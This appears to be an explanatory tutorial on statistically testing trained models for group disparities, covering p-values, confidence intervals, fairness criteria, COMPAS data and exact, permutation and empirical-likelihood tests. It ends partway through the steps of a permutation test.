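# Testing a trained model's predictions for group disparities, and what a reported p-value of zero means

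## What a test for group disparity asks

A test for group disparity uses statistics to compare how a trained model treats two groups of people, such as the women and the men among a firm's job applicants. An auditor runs the model on a test set, which consists of labelled records not used in training, and computes a rate for each group from the model's predictions. The two rates almost always differ a little, so the auditor wants to know whether the difference is larger than chance would produce if the model treated both groups alike in the population the records came from. The test usually gives a p-value, a probability that software sometimes prints as 0.

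A test set is a sample, so the rates measured on it depend partly on chance. Even if the model always returns the same decision for the same application, a second test set of the same size would contain different applicants and give slightly different rates. Two groups with identical rates in the population will therefore show unequal rates in nearly every sample.

### Rates and disparities

A hypothetical hiring model is run on a test set of 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B. It selects 300 from A and 250 from B. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model selects, so the rates are 0.30 and 0.25. The disparity is the difference between the two groups in a rate like this, here 0.05, or five percentage points. Some auditors prefer the ratio, which is 0.25/0.30 ≈ 0.83.

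A selection rate doesn't measure whether the model chose well. Suppose experienced recruiters have labeled each applicant in the test set "qualified" or "unqualified". The true positive rate is then the share of qualified applicants that the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that it selects.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 300 |
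| Qualified and selected | 240 | 180 |
| Unqualified and selected | 60 | 70 |
| Selection rate | 300/1,000 = 0.30 | 250/1,000 = 0.25 |
| True positive rate | 240/400 = 0.60 | 180/300 = 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 60/600 = 0.10 | 70/700 = 0.10 |

With these labels, the model has a disparity of 0.05 in selection rate and none in the other two rates. A test can't determine which rate matters, so the auditor has to decide that before testing. The calculation below concerns the selection rate.

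### From a difference to a p-value

The null hypothesis is the statement the auditor tries to reject. Here, it is that the model selects the two groups at equal rates in the population, so the population disparity is zero. The two-sided alternative is that the rates differ, in either direction.

The z-test is the standard tool for comparing two proportions, and Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas*, a page of course notes, sets out its steps. The two groups must be independent, and each needs at least 10 people selected and 10 not selected, a condition the hiring example easily meets.

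If the null hypothesis is true, a single selection rate underlies both groups, and the auditor estimates it by pooling them:

(300 + 250) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.275

Next comes the standard error, the standard deviation that the difference would have over repeated test sets. Under the null hypothesis it is

√(0.275 × 0.725 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) = √0.00039875 = 0.020

The test statistic is the number whose extreme values count against the null hypothesis. In a z-test it is the observed difference divided by the standard error. With the standard error carried to one more significant figure, this gives

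z = (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.01997 = 2.50

To judge whether 2.50 is extreme, the auditor needs the null distribution, which is the distribution z would have over repeated test sets if the null hypothesis were true. With samples of this size, it is very nearly the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Sampling variation alone would then produce a difference larger than 0.020, in either direction, in about a third of test sets, and larger than 0.039 in about one in twenty.

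The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The normal curve has an area of 0.006 above 2.50 and the same area below −2.50, so the p-value is 0.012. If the model selected both groups at the same rate in the population, about 12 test sets in 1,000 would show a gap of five points or more in either direction. An auditor who decided beforehand to look only for a disadvantage to group B would count one tail and report 0.006.

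The auditor then compares the p-value with the significance level and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below that level. With a p-value of 0.012, the hiring model fails at the customary level of 0.05 but would have passed at 0.01. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) traces this procedure to two schools that never agreed. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a graded measure of the evidence in one set of data. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a rule that would limit how often decisions are wrong over many uses, so their threshold has to be set before anyone looks at the data. Modern practice mixes the two, and much confusion comes from treating 0.012, which is a result calculated from the data, as an error rate like 0.05.

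### Two kinds of error, and an interval

A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. If the hiring model selected both groups at the same rate, 5% of test sets would produce a difference of more than 0.039 and lead an auditor working at the 0.05 level to report a disparity. A Type II error is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis. If the population disparity were 0.05, differences from repeated test sets would scatter around 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.020, and about 29% of them would fall below 0.039 and go unreported. The test's power, meaning its probability of detecting a disparity of that size, would therefore be about 71%.

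A confidence interval gives the auditor more to work with than a verdict. Penn State's notes use a different standard error for it, because an interval does not start from the assumption that the two rates are equal. Each group keeps its own rate:

√(0.30 × 0.70/1,000 + 0.25 × 0.75/1,000) = 0.020

The two standard errors agree to three decimal places here, though they need not. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, from 0.011 to 0.089. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes such an interval as the range of effect sizes that a test would not reject at the 0.05 level. The hiring data are therefore compatible with a population disparity of 1.5 percentage points, and also with one of 8. If every assumption held, 95% of the intervals computed this way over many test sets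 would contain the population disparity, but this does not mean that the interval from 0.011 to 0.089 has a 95% probability of containing it.

### What a p-value of 0.012 does not mean

The p-value of 0.012 was calculated by assuming that the model is fair, in the sense of selecting both groups equally, so it does not mean there is a 1.2% probability that the model is fair. Suppose 1,000 hiring models are each tested on their own set of 2,000 applicants, and 900 of them select both groups equally while 100 have a population disparity of 0.05. About 11 of the 900 fair models will have a p-value of 0.012 or less. So will about 50 of the other 100, because an observed gap is above its true value half the time. Of these 61 models, 11 are fair, or 18%. If the 1,000 models had been split evenly between fair and unfair, the figure would have been about 2%. The probability that a model is fair depends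 on how common fair models were to begin with, which can't be estimated from one model's test set.

People with statistical training make this mistake too. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, clinicians and statistics teachers. In one survey on what a significant result means, only 13.2% of respondents rejected all the wrong answers. In another, 12.5% of statisticians and epidemiologists correctly answered two questions about whether a significant result proves a hypothesis or gives its probability. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the questionnaires varied widely and a few had a wrong answer marked as correct, but misunderstandings appeared in every kind of group studied.

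The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the disparity, which is 0.05 here. It combines the disparity with its standard error, so the same two rates would give a different p-value at a different sample size. Greenland and colleagues give the example of two experiments, one with a difference of 3 and a standard error of 1, the other with a difference of 12 and a standard error of 4. Both have a p-value of 0.003, although one effect is four times the other. Whether five percentage points is a lot for a hiring model depends on the jobs and applicants, and the auditor should judge that using the confidence interval.

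The test also cannot identify the cause of a disparity. In the table above, the whole gap in selection rates comes from the labels, which mark more people in group A as qualified. More of them may have been qualified, or the recruiters may have undervalued group B and the model learned to do the same. The counts are 300 and 250 in both cases, so the p-value is 0.012 in both. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a legitimate feature such as education may also correlate with gender and produce a gap. The best-known case is graduate admission at Berkeley in 1973, which Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015) use as a warning in *FairTest*. The overall rates seemed to disfavour women, but individual departments showed no bias or a bias in favour of women.

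The fault may also lie in the testing rather than the model. A p-value depends on every assumption behind its calculation, including that the sampling was random and that nobody picked this result out of several because its p-value was small. Greenland and colleagues stress that a very small p-value does not show which of these assumptions failed.

A large p-value can be misread as evidence that there is no disparity. Had the model selected 270 people in group B, the difference would have been 0.03 and the p-value 0.14, and the auditor could not have rejected the null hypothesis. But the 95% interval would have run from −0.010 to 0.070, so the data would still have been compatible with a seven-point disparity. This misreading is less common when results are reported with confidence intervals. In research among Australian students that Lytsy and colleagues summarise, 39% read a non-significant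 result as "no effect" when they saw a test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

The American Statistical Association addressed most of these points in a 2016 statement, which Wasserstein and Lazar introduce in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*. The association adds that nobody should base a business or policy decision only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. The statement's editors note that nothing in it was new.

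### From employment tests to fairness toolkits

Statistical comparison of groups is much older than machine learning. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by agencies with federal funding, and the standardised tests then common in hiring and education immediately came under suspicion. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reviews the resulting research. Anne Cleary, of the Educational Testing Service, compared SAT scores with later college grades at three institutions and found little evidence that the test was a biased predictor for Black students. Later, larger studies found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a fair test should have the same true positive rate in every group, a criterion that machine-learning researchers reintroduced in 2016 as "equality of opportunity".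 Work on such criteria had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s, without agreement on which one to use.

FairTest was an early attempt to give software developers statistical tests of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues treated an unexplained association between a program's outputs and a protected group as a bug to be found and fixed. In one trial, they built a model that predicted hospital visits and found that its errors were concentrated among elderly patients. Broader toolkits followed, such as AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and Fairlearn, which compute many rates for many groups. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, a 2020 paper from LinkedIn, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues noted that many such packages had no formal hypothesis test, and showed that the test in FairTest was not valid for its stated purpose.

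Without a test, auditors have compared the observed disparity with a fixed threshold. A common choice is the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. The hiring model passes with a ratio of 0.83, although its gap is larger than chance would readily explain. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) object that a fixed threshold applies the same standard to a group of 10 people as to a group of 10,000. On standard benchmark data, they found that thresholds missed statistically significant disparities and also flagged gaps that could not be distinguished statistically from zero. Dividing people by two attributes at once, such as race and gender, was enough to produce these false flags. For large groups, they propose a close variant of the z-test with the unpooled standard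 error in the denominator, which gives the same p-value of 0.012 for the hiring model.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, compared the older practice of acting on the observed gap alone with a rule that also weighs uncertainty and group size. In their simulations, the rule reduced average decision loss by 19.2%, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed disparities. That figure depends on the loss they assigned to each mistake. They do not consider a significance test sufficient either. Their rule has four possible outcomes: correct the model, collect more data, keep watching, or do nothing for now.

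## Choosing the hypothesis and the test statistic

The test of the hiring model examined whether this model selects groups A and B at equal rates in the population its 2,000 applicants came from. An auditor could instead have tested the procedure that trained the model, compared a different rate, or looked only for a disadvantage to group B. These choices determine the formula for the test statistic and sometimes the data the auditor needs, so the auditor makes them before the test, as with the significance level.

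### One model or the procedure that trains it

For a fixed model, the only chance involved is which applicants happened to land in the test set, and the standard error of 0.020 covers that. A firm that retrains its model every month has a different question. Each training run uses new data or new random settings and produces a model with its own population disparity. Suppose those disparities vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.040. The observed gap of 0.05 then estimates the procedure's average disparity with a standard error of

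√(0.020² + 0.040²) = 0.0447

and z drops from 2.50 to 1.12, for a p-value of 0.26. A larger test set would shrink only the first term. To shrink the second, the auditor has to train and test several models.

Ferrara and colleagues retrained a model on 20 random splits of each of their data sets and audited it each time. One data set came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For one small group of defendants, a fixed threshold indicated unfairness in about half the splits, while the significance test gave the same result in all 20. For one group in a set of census records, even the test's result changed with the split, so a single audit there would have described only one model and one test set. Because the splits reuse the same records, the 20 results are not independent evidence.

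The auditor also has to say which people the claim covers. ProPublica, a news organisation, assembled a file of COMPAS defendants that fairness researchers have used ever since. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that the file contains too many people who reoffended, because of an error in a screening-date cutoff. Correcting the cutoff lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

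The error has little effect on the false positive rate or the false negative rate (the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels low-risk), because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. But it raises the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high-risk who went on to reoffend. For a model with a true positive rate of 0.65 and a false positive rate of 0.35, roughly those of COMPAS, the correction alone would lower the positive predictive value from 0.60 to 0.51.

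### Which disparity

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) sorts the usual fairness criteria into three families. Independence requires equal selection rates across groups. Separation requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Sufficiency requires predictions to be equally reliable in each group, with equal positive predictive values and equal false omission rates (the share of people with a negative prediction who turn out positive). In general, no model can satisfy all three, and the paper treats the choice among them as a matter of ethical values.

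The hiring model shows where the conflict comes from. Its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.60 and its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.10 in both groups, so it satisfies separation in the test set. But 40% of group A is qualified, against 30% of group B. If π is the qualified share, then

positive predictive value = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

which comes to 0.80 for group A and 0.72 for group B. A test on that difference has a p-value of 0.03. The test on selection rates gave 0.012, and a test on true positive rates would give 1. Three auditors could report all three figures from the same 2,000 applicants, each of them correctly.

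Ferrara distinguishes these disparities, which compare whole groups, from conditional disparities, which compare people with the same legitimate features. For a conditional disparity, the null hypothesis might be that a ranking does not depend on gender among applicants with equal education. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Ferrara's method for rankings with a secret scoring formula removes the part of both the ranking and the protected attribute that the observed features explain, then measures the association that remains. Some models favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, and a comparison of selection rates can't detect this when the effects cancel.

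### Direction and tolerance

The hiring model's p-value of 0.012 came from a two-sided test. A one-sided test gave half that, but it is valid only if the auditor named the disadvantaged group before seeing the data. Choosing the side after seeing the data doubles the real error rate, so at a nominal level of 0.05, a model with no disparity would fail 10% of the time.

A one-sided test suits a complaint by a particular group, but it cannot detect a gap in the other direction, however large. For some disparities, people can disagree about which direction is adverse. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS has a higher positive predictive value for Black defendants than for white defendants, which means that Black defendants labeled high-risk reoffended more often than white defendants with the same label. It isn't obvious which group this harms.

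After rejecting the null hypothesis in a two-sided test, most auditors name the group that does worse. They can name the wrong group even when a disparity exists, because the observed gap may have the opposite sign to the real one. DiCiccio and colleagues point out that these directional errors can be frequent when the test statistic is a raw difference and the two groups differ in spread. In large samples, a studentised statistic (an estimate divided by its estimated standard error) keeps the probability of a directional error at or below half the significance level.

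The usual null hypothesis is exact equality, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) notes in its review of earlier tests. An auditor can instead test against a tolerance, the largest disparity the auditor decided in advance to treat as negligible. For a one-sided test, the auditor subtracts the tolerance from the observed gap before dividing by the standard error.

### The strong and the weak null hypothesis

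"No difference between the groups" can mean two things. Under the strong null hypothesis, the groups have identical distributions of features and outcomes. In the hiring example, A and B would need the same mix of education, experience and everything else the model uses, and the same share of qualified applicants. Under the weak null hypothesis, only the chosen metric has to be equal in the two groups.

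Auditors nearly always mean the weak null hypothesis, because they want to know whether the model performs equally well for both groups even when the groups' qualified shares differ. If those shares differ in the population as they do in the hiring data, the strong null hypothesis is false whatever the model does, so an auditor who rejects it learns about the applicants rather than the model.

DiCiccio and colleagues also describe an intermediate hypothesis, in which the features have the same distribution among the positive cases of both groups, and likewise among the negative cases. It allows the groups to contain different shares of qualified people, but it requires qualified applicants from A and B to have the same distribution of features, which is more than is necessary to audit true positive rates.

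The distinction matters because a test can use the wrong standard error if it assumes the strong null hypothesis. DiCiccio and colleagues simulated two groups of 200 people, with about 160 positive cases in one group and 40 in the other. The classifier had a true positive rate of 0.90 in both, so the weak null hypothesis was true. The difference between the observed rates has a standard error of

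√(0.90 × 0.10/160 + 0.90 × 0.10/40) = 0.053

If the groups had identical distributions, each would have about 100 positive cases, and the standard error would be only 0.042. A permutation test that in effect used this smaller standard error rejected the null hypothesis in 12.2% of simulations at the 0.05 level. After DiCiccio and colleagues studentised the statistic, the test rejected it in 4.9% of simulations.

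This problem does not arise with selection rates. A decision has only two possible values, so two groups with equal selection rates have identical distributions of decisions.

### The difference in selection rates

Let p_A and p_B be the observed selection rates, n_A and n_B the group sizes, and p the rate in the two groups combined. The pooled statistic is

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

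and the unpooled statistic, which is studentised, is

z = (p_A − p_B) / √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

With groups of equal size n, the squared standard errors differ by only (p_A − p_B)²/(2n), which is why both versions gave 2.50 for the hiring model. They can disagree when one group is much smaller. Suppose a model selects 17 of 100 people in a minority group and 1,000 of 10,000 in the majority. The majority almost entirely determines the pooled rate, so the pooled formula uses the variance of a 10% rate for the minority and gives z = 2.31 and a p-value of 0.02. The unpooled formula uses the minority's own 17% and gives z = 1.86 and a p-value of 0.06. An exact binomial calculation that takes the majority's rate as known at 10% gives about 0.03, so the pooled version is closer here. The pooled variance is the right one under the null hypothesis, but the unpooled version agrees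 with the usual confidence interval, and an auditor can adapt it to a tolerance.

Both approximations fail when counts are small, because the number of people selected can then take only a few values and its distribution is lopsided. The minority group of 100 meets the Penn State minimum of 10 selected and 10 not selected, but not the minimum of 30 of each set by Ferrara and colleagues, who use a different method for smaller counts. If a model selects nobody in a group, the unpooled formula gives that group a variance of zero, as if the auditor had measured its selection rate without error.

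### The ratio of selection rates

Auditors who prefer the ratio, 0.83 for the hiring model, usually test its natural logarithm, ln(p_B/p_A), which is zero when the rates are equal. The ratio can't go below 0 but has no upper limit, so its distribution is skewed, while the logarithm's is more symmetrical. Swapping the groups changes the logarithm's sign but not its size.

The standard error comes from the delta method, which replaces a curved function with a straight line near the true value. Write P_B for group B's selection rate in the population. The observed rate p_B lies close to it in a large sample, and the slope of the logarithm at P_B is 1/P_B, so

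ln p_B ≈ ln P_B + (p_B − P_B)/P_B

The only random part on the right is p_B, whose variance is P_B(1 − P_B)/n_B. Dividing a quantity by P_B divides its variance by P_B², which leaves

Var(ln p_B) ≈ (1 − P_B)/(n_B P_B)

The same holds for group A. The groups are independent, so the variance of the difference between the logarithms is the sum of the two variances. Putting in the observed rates gives the standard error:

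√( (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) ) = √(0.70/300 + 0.75/250) = 0.073

The logarithm of 0.83 is −0.182, so z = −2.50. A 95% interval for the logarithm runs from −0.325 to −0.039, which becomes 0.72 to 0.96 for the ratio. The test rejects equal rates because the interval excludes 1, but we cannot tell from these data whether the model meets the four-fifths rule in the population, because the interval includes 0.80.

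The denominators under the root are the numbers of people selected, 300 and 250. The ratio is therefore imprecise when a model selects few people, however many apply. With 10 selected out of 1,000 in one group and 5 out of 1,000 in the other, the ratio is 0.50 and its interval runs from 0.17 to 1.46. The normal approximation is doubtful with counts this low, and if nobody in a group is selected, the logarithm is undefined.

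Ferrara and colleagues prove a general version of the delta method for any smooth function of the cell frequencies in a table of groups, outcomes and predictions. Let V be the list of the function's slopes with respect to each frequency, and Σ the matrix of variances and covariances of a single record's cell indicators. The standard error is then √(VᵀΣV/n). This formula covers the selection-rate difference, the selection-rate ratio and the difference in true positive rates, and software can compute it in one step. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues compared formulas like these with the bootstrap, which estimates a standard error by resampling the data many times. On census data, the formulas gave consistent results in less computing time.

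### True and false positive rates

A true positive rate is a proportion, but its denominator depends on chance. The auditor who draws 1,000 people from group A does not decide in advance that 400 of them will be qualified, and a second sample might contain 385. The delta method handles this, and in large samples the result is simple. The standard error has the same form as the unpooled one for selection rates, with the number of positive cases in place of the group size:

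√( TPR_A(1 − TPR_A)/m_A + TPR_B(1 − TPR_B)/m_B )

Here m_A and m_B are the numbers of people in each group who are actually positive. For false positive rates, they are the numbers who are actually negative. The difference between the hiring model's true positive rates has a standard error of √(0.24/400 + 0.24/300) = 0.037, almost double that for selection rates on the same test set. Both observed true positive rates are 0.60, but the 95% interval for the disparity runs from −0.073 to 0.073.

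The normal approximation for a group's true positive rate is reliable only if the group has enough positives. A test set of 10,000 records may contain only 15 people from a small group who have a rare disease, which is too few. The approximation is also poor for rates very close to 0 or 1.

The online tutorial *Algorithmic Fairness* lists the COMPAS counts for Black and white defendants and treats a score of 5 or more as a high-risk prediction. The unpooled formula gives the following results.

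| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants | Difference | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 2,174/3,696 = 0.588 | 854/2,454 = 0.348 | 0.240 | 19.1 |
| True positive rate | 1,369/1,901 = 0.720 | 505/966 = 0.523 | 0.197 | 10.3 |
| False positive rate | 805/1,795 = 0.448 | 349/1,488 = 0.235 | 0.214 | 13.3 |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369/2,174 = 0.630 | 505/854 = 0.591 | 0.038 | 1.94 |
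| False omission rate | 532/1,522 = 0.350 | 461/1,600 = 0.288 | 0.061 | 3.69 |

The gap in false positive rates is more than 13 standard errors from zero. The gap in positive predictive values has a p-value of about 0.05, almost exactly the customary threshold. The inflated reoffending rate in ProPublica's file also affects the last two rows more than the two above them.

### The difference in AUC

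Many models give each person a score, and someone later chooses the cutoff. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures how well the scores rank people and does not depend on the cutoff. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

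To estimate it, the auditor compares every positive case in a group with every negative case and records the share of pairs in the right order, counting ties as half. The pairs overlap, since each person appears in many of them, so the auditor can't treat them as independent observations. DeLong's method, which DiCiccio and colleagues suggest for this purpose, gets the variance from individual people instead. Each positive case receives the share of negative cases that it outranks, and each negative case receives the share of positive cases that outrank it. If s₊² and s₋² are the sample variances of these two sets of shares, and m₊ and m₋ the numbers of positive and negative cases, then

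Var(AUC) ≈ s₊²/m₊ + s₋²/m₋

For example, suppose three positive cases score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negative cases score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The positive case scores higher in seven of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. The positive cases outscore 1, 2/3 and 2/3 of the negative cases, and these shares have a variance of 0.037. The negative cases are outscored by 1/3, 1 and 1 of the positive cases, and these shares have a variance of 0.148. The variance of the AUC is 0.037/3 + 0.148/3 = 0.062, and the standard error is 0.25.

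For a disparity between two separate groups, the auditor adds the variances:

z = (AUC_A − AUC_B) / √( Var(AUC_A) + Var(AUC_B) )

Two groups can have the same AUC but very different variances, because each variance depends on how the group divides into positive and negative cases. The normal approximation becomes unreliable when a group has few positive or few negative cases, or when its AUC is close to 1. If the model ranks a group perfectly, every share equals 1 and the estimated variance is zero.

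Two groups can also have equal AUCs when the model's scores put one of them at an unfair disadvantage. If a model subtracted the same amount from every score in group B, the group's AUC would not change, because its members would stay in the same order. But with a common cutoff, fewer people from B would be selected.

### A calibration comparison

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that of the people with a score of 0.7, about 70% turn out positive. To compare two groups, the auditor can take each person's outcome (1 or 0) minus the score and average these errors within each group. With r_A and r_B for the averages and v_A and v_B for the sample variances of the errors,

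z = (r_A − r_B) / √( v_A/n_A + v_B/n_B )

This detects a model whose scores are too high on average for one group. It can miss a model that is too high for low-risk members of a group and too low for high-risk ones, because the errors cancel. The remedy is to divide the scores into bands, compute z in each band, and add the squares. If the groups are equally well calibrated in every band, the sum follows approximately a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are bands. (A chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables.)

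COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities, so the auditor compares the groups' reoffending rates directly within each band. With two bands, above and below the cutoff, the test statistic is the sum of the squared values in the table's last two rows, 1.94² + 3.69² = 17.4. On two degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.0002. The high-risk band alone gives a borderline result, but the difference is clear in the low-risk band, where 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white defendants reoffended.

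Narrow bands may hold too few people for the normal approximation, especially at the top of the scale. Within a wide band, one group may score higher on average than the other and have a higher outcome rate for that reason alone. If the scores are probabilities, comparing errors instead of raw outcomes largely removes this effect.

### Several groups

For more than two groups, Pearson's chi-square test compares the observed count in each cell of the table with the count expected if every group had the overall selection rate:

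χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

If the hiring example also had a group C, with 110 of 500 people selected, the overall selection rate would be 660/2,500 = 0.264, and the expected numbers selected would be 264, 264 and 132. The chi-squared statistic is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over the selected and unselected cells of every group, which here is 12.7. The degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of groups, so there are two, and the p-value is 0.002. With two groups, the statistic is exactly the square of the pooled z. A common rule is that the chi-squared approximation needs an expected count of at least five in every cell.

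The same idea extends to true positive rates or AUCs. The auditor weights each group's estimate by the inverse of its squared standard error, takes the weighted average, and sums the squared distances from that average using the same weights. If the population values are equal, this sum also approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of groups. The approximation needs every group's estimate to be close to normally distributed, so the smallest group limits its accuracy.

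### Empirical likelihood

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that compares a group's average on some metric with a reference value. The test needs no explicit formula for the standard error and builds on a method that the statistician Art Owen introduced in 1988.

Suppose that a firm's policy fixes the selection rate at 0.30, and the auditor asks whether group B, with 250 of 1,000 selected, departs from it. The method gives every record a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Without further constraints, equal weights have the largest product. The null hypothesis adds the constraint that the weighted selection rate in group B must be 0.30, and the method looks for the weights that satisfy it with the largest possible product. Here it multiplies the weight of each selected applicant by 6/5 and that of each unselected applicant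 by 14/15. The more the weights have to move, the worse the null hypothesis fits. The statistic is minus twice the logarithm of the new product divided by the old one:

−2 × (250 ln(6/5) + 750 ln(14/15)) = 12.3

In large samples it follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom if the null hypothesis is true, so the p-value is 0.0004.

For a general metric, let M_i be the value for person i, θ the reference value and ε the disparity under test. Set g_i = M_i − θ − ε for members of the group and g_i = 0 for everyone else. The best weights are 1/(n(1 + λg_i)), where the computer finds λ by solving

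Σ g_i/(1 + λg_i) = 0

and the statistic is 2 Σ ln(1 + λg_i). A joint test of m groups has m degrees of freedom. The one-sided version sets the statistic to zero when the estimate does not exceed the limit under test, and otherwise halves the p-value.

Tang and colleagues assume independent records from a single population, groups that each make up a fixed share of that population, and a bounded metric that varies within each group, but they do not assume any particular distribution. Their method has no solution if a model selects nobody in a group, because no weights can then satisfy the constraint.

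The paper's simulations used squared prediction errors in two, five or ten groups. With 2,000 records, the method's joint 95% confidence regions contained the true disparities in 94% to 95% of runs, compared with 89% to 93% for a bootstrap method. A faster variant, which replaces the product of weights with a squared distance, was less accurate with ten groups at that sample size, containing the true disparities in 91% of runs. Only this variant achieves the saving in computing time of several orders of magnitude claimed in the paper's summary. With ten groups and 4,000 records, the bootstrap took 50 minutes, the original method 28 minutes and the variant about two seconds. The original method also did better than a t-test on skewed data in small and moderate samples, and the two agreed in large samples.

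All these simulations used a known reference value. In practice the auditor often has to estimate it from the same test set, and the statistic then generally does not keep the same chi-square distribution, although Tang and colleagues state that it does. Without a policy rate, the 0.30 in the example is the observed rate in group A, which has a standard error of 0.014. Treating it as known produced the p-value of 0.0004, whereas the two-proportion test, which includes the uncertainty in both groups, gave 0.012.

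The same thing happens in their analysis of COMPAS. They report a 95% interval of 0.018 to 0.058 for the difference in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants and call the disparity significant. The counts in the table reproduce that interval almost exactly if we treat the value for white defendants, 0.591, as having no sampling error. But that value comes from only 854 people. Including the variance of both groups gives an interval of −0.0003 to 0.077 and a p-value of about 0.05.

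In October 2026, three of the four authors published a follow-up, *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu), with a stricter condition. The error in the reference value must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of records, n, grows. The error in an average from the same test set shrinks at exactly that rate, so the average doesn't qualify, yet the new paper's COMPAS analysis still estimates the white value this way. An auditor who compares two groups should count the sampling error of both, unless the reference group is so much larger that its sampling error is negligible.

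## Obtaining the null distribution

For the z statistics above, the null distribution is standard normal in large samples. When the test set is small, or the metric has no convenient formula, the auditor has to build the null distribution from the data by counting every possible assignment of people to groups, shuffling the group labels at random many times, or resampling the records. These methods don't all test the same hypothesis, even though they look alike in code. When used to compare error rates, the simplest shuffle and the simplest resampling can reject a true null hypothesis more than twice as often as they should.

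### Counting every assignment

Suppose a firm tries a model on 16 applicants, 8 from each group, and the model selects 6 from group A and 2 from group B. The pooled selection rate is 0.50, which gives a standard error of 0.25. The groups' selection rates differ by 0.50, so z = 0.50/0.25 = 2.00 and the p-value is 0.046. But the counts are well below the z-test's minimum of 10.

Fisher's exact test obtains the null distribution by counting instead of using the normal curve. The auditor treats the group sizes and the total of 8 selections as fixed. If group membership is unrelated to selection, every way of choosing which 8 of the 16 applicants belong to group A is equally likely. There are 12,870 ways, and C(8, k) × C(8, 8 − k) of them put k selected applicants in group A, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

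| Selected from A | Selected from B | Assignments | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 1 | 64 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 2 | 784 | 0.061 |
| 5 | 3 | 3,136 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 4 | 4,900 | 0.381 |
| 3 | 5 | 3,136 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 6 | 784 | 0.061 |
| 1 | 7 | 64 | 0.005 |
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The two-sided p-value is the sum of the probabilities of all rows that are no more probable than the observed one. These are the top three and bottom three rows, so the p-value is 1,698/12,870 = 0.13.

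The formula gave 0.046, which is too small. If the model selected half of each population, a gap of four or more selections would occur in 7.7% of test sets of this size. Fisher's 0.13 is too large. With the total fixed at 8, only nine results are possible, and the test rejects at the 0.05 level only if one group has 7 or 8 of the selections, which has a probability of 0.01 under the null hypothesis. The false positive rate of Fisher's test never exceeds the significance level, but in small samples it is often so far below that level that the test misses real disparities. For the hiring model with 2,000 applicants, the choice of test hardly matters, since Fisher's test gives about 0.014 and the z-test gives 0.012.

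The Python package equiboots, which compares model metrics across groups, automatically replaces the chi-square test with Fisher's test when more than a fifth of the expected counts in a two-by-two table are below 5. In this example, all four expected counts are 4. With more than two groups, equiboots keeps the chi-square result and prints a warning.

### The permutation test

Fisher's test is a special case of the permutation test, which works for any statistic. For the hiring model, the number of ways to assign 2,000 applicants to the two groups has 601 digits. Fisher's test can manage this because only the number selected matters, but a difference in AUC offers no such shortcut. The auditor therefore uses a random sample of the possible assignments:

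1. Compute the test statistic on the real data.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the records. Keep the group sizes unchanged, and keep each person's score, decision and outcome together.
3. Compute the statistic again on the shuffled data, including any standard error it contains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 m times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), which counts the real data as one more shuffle.

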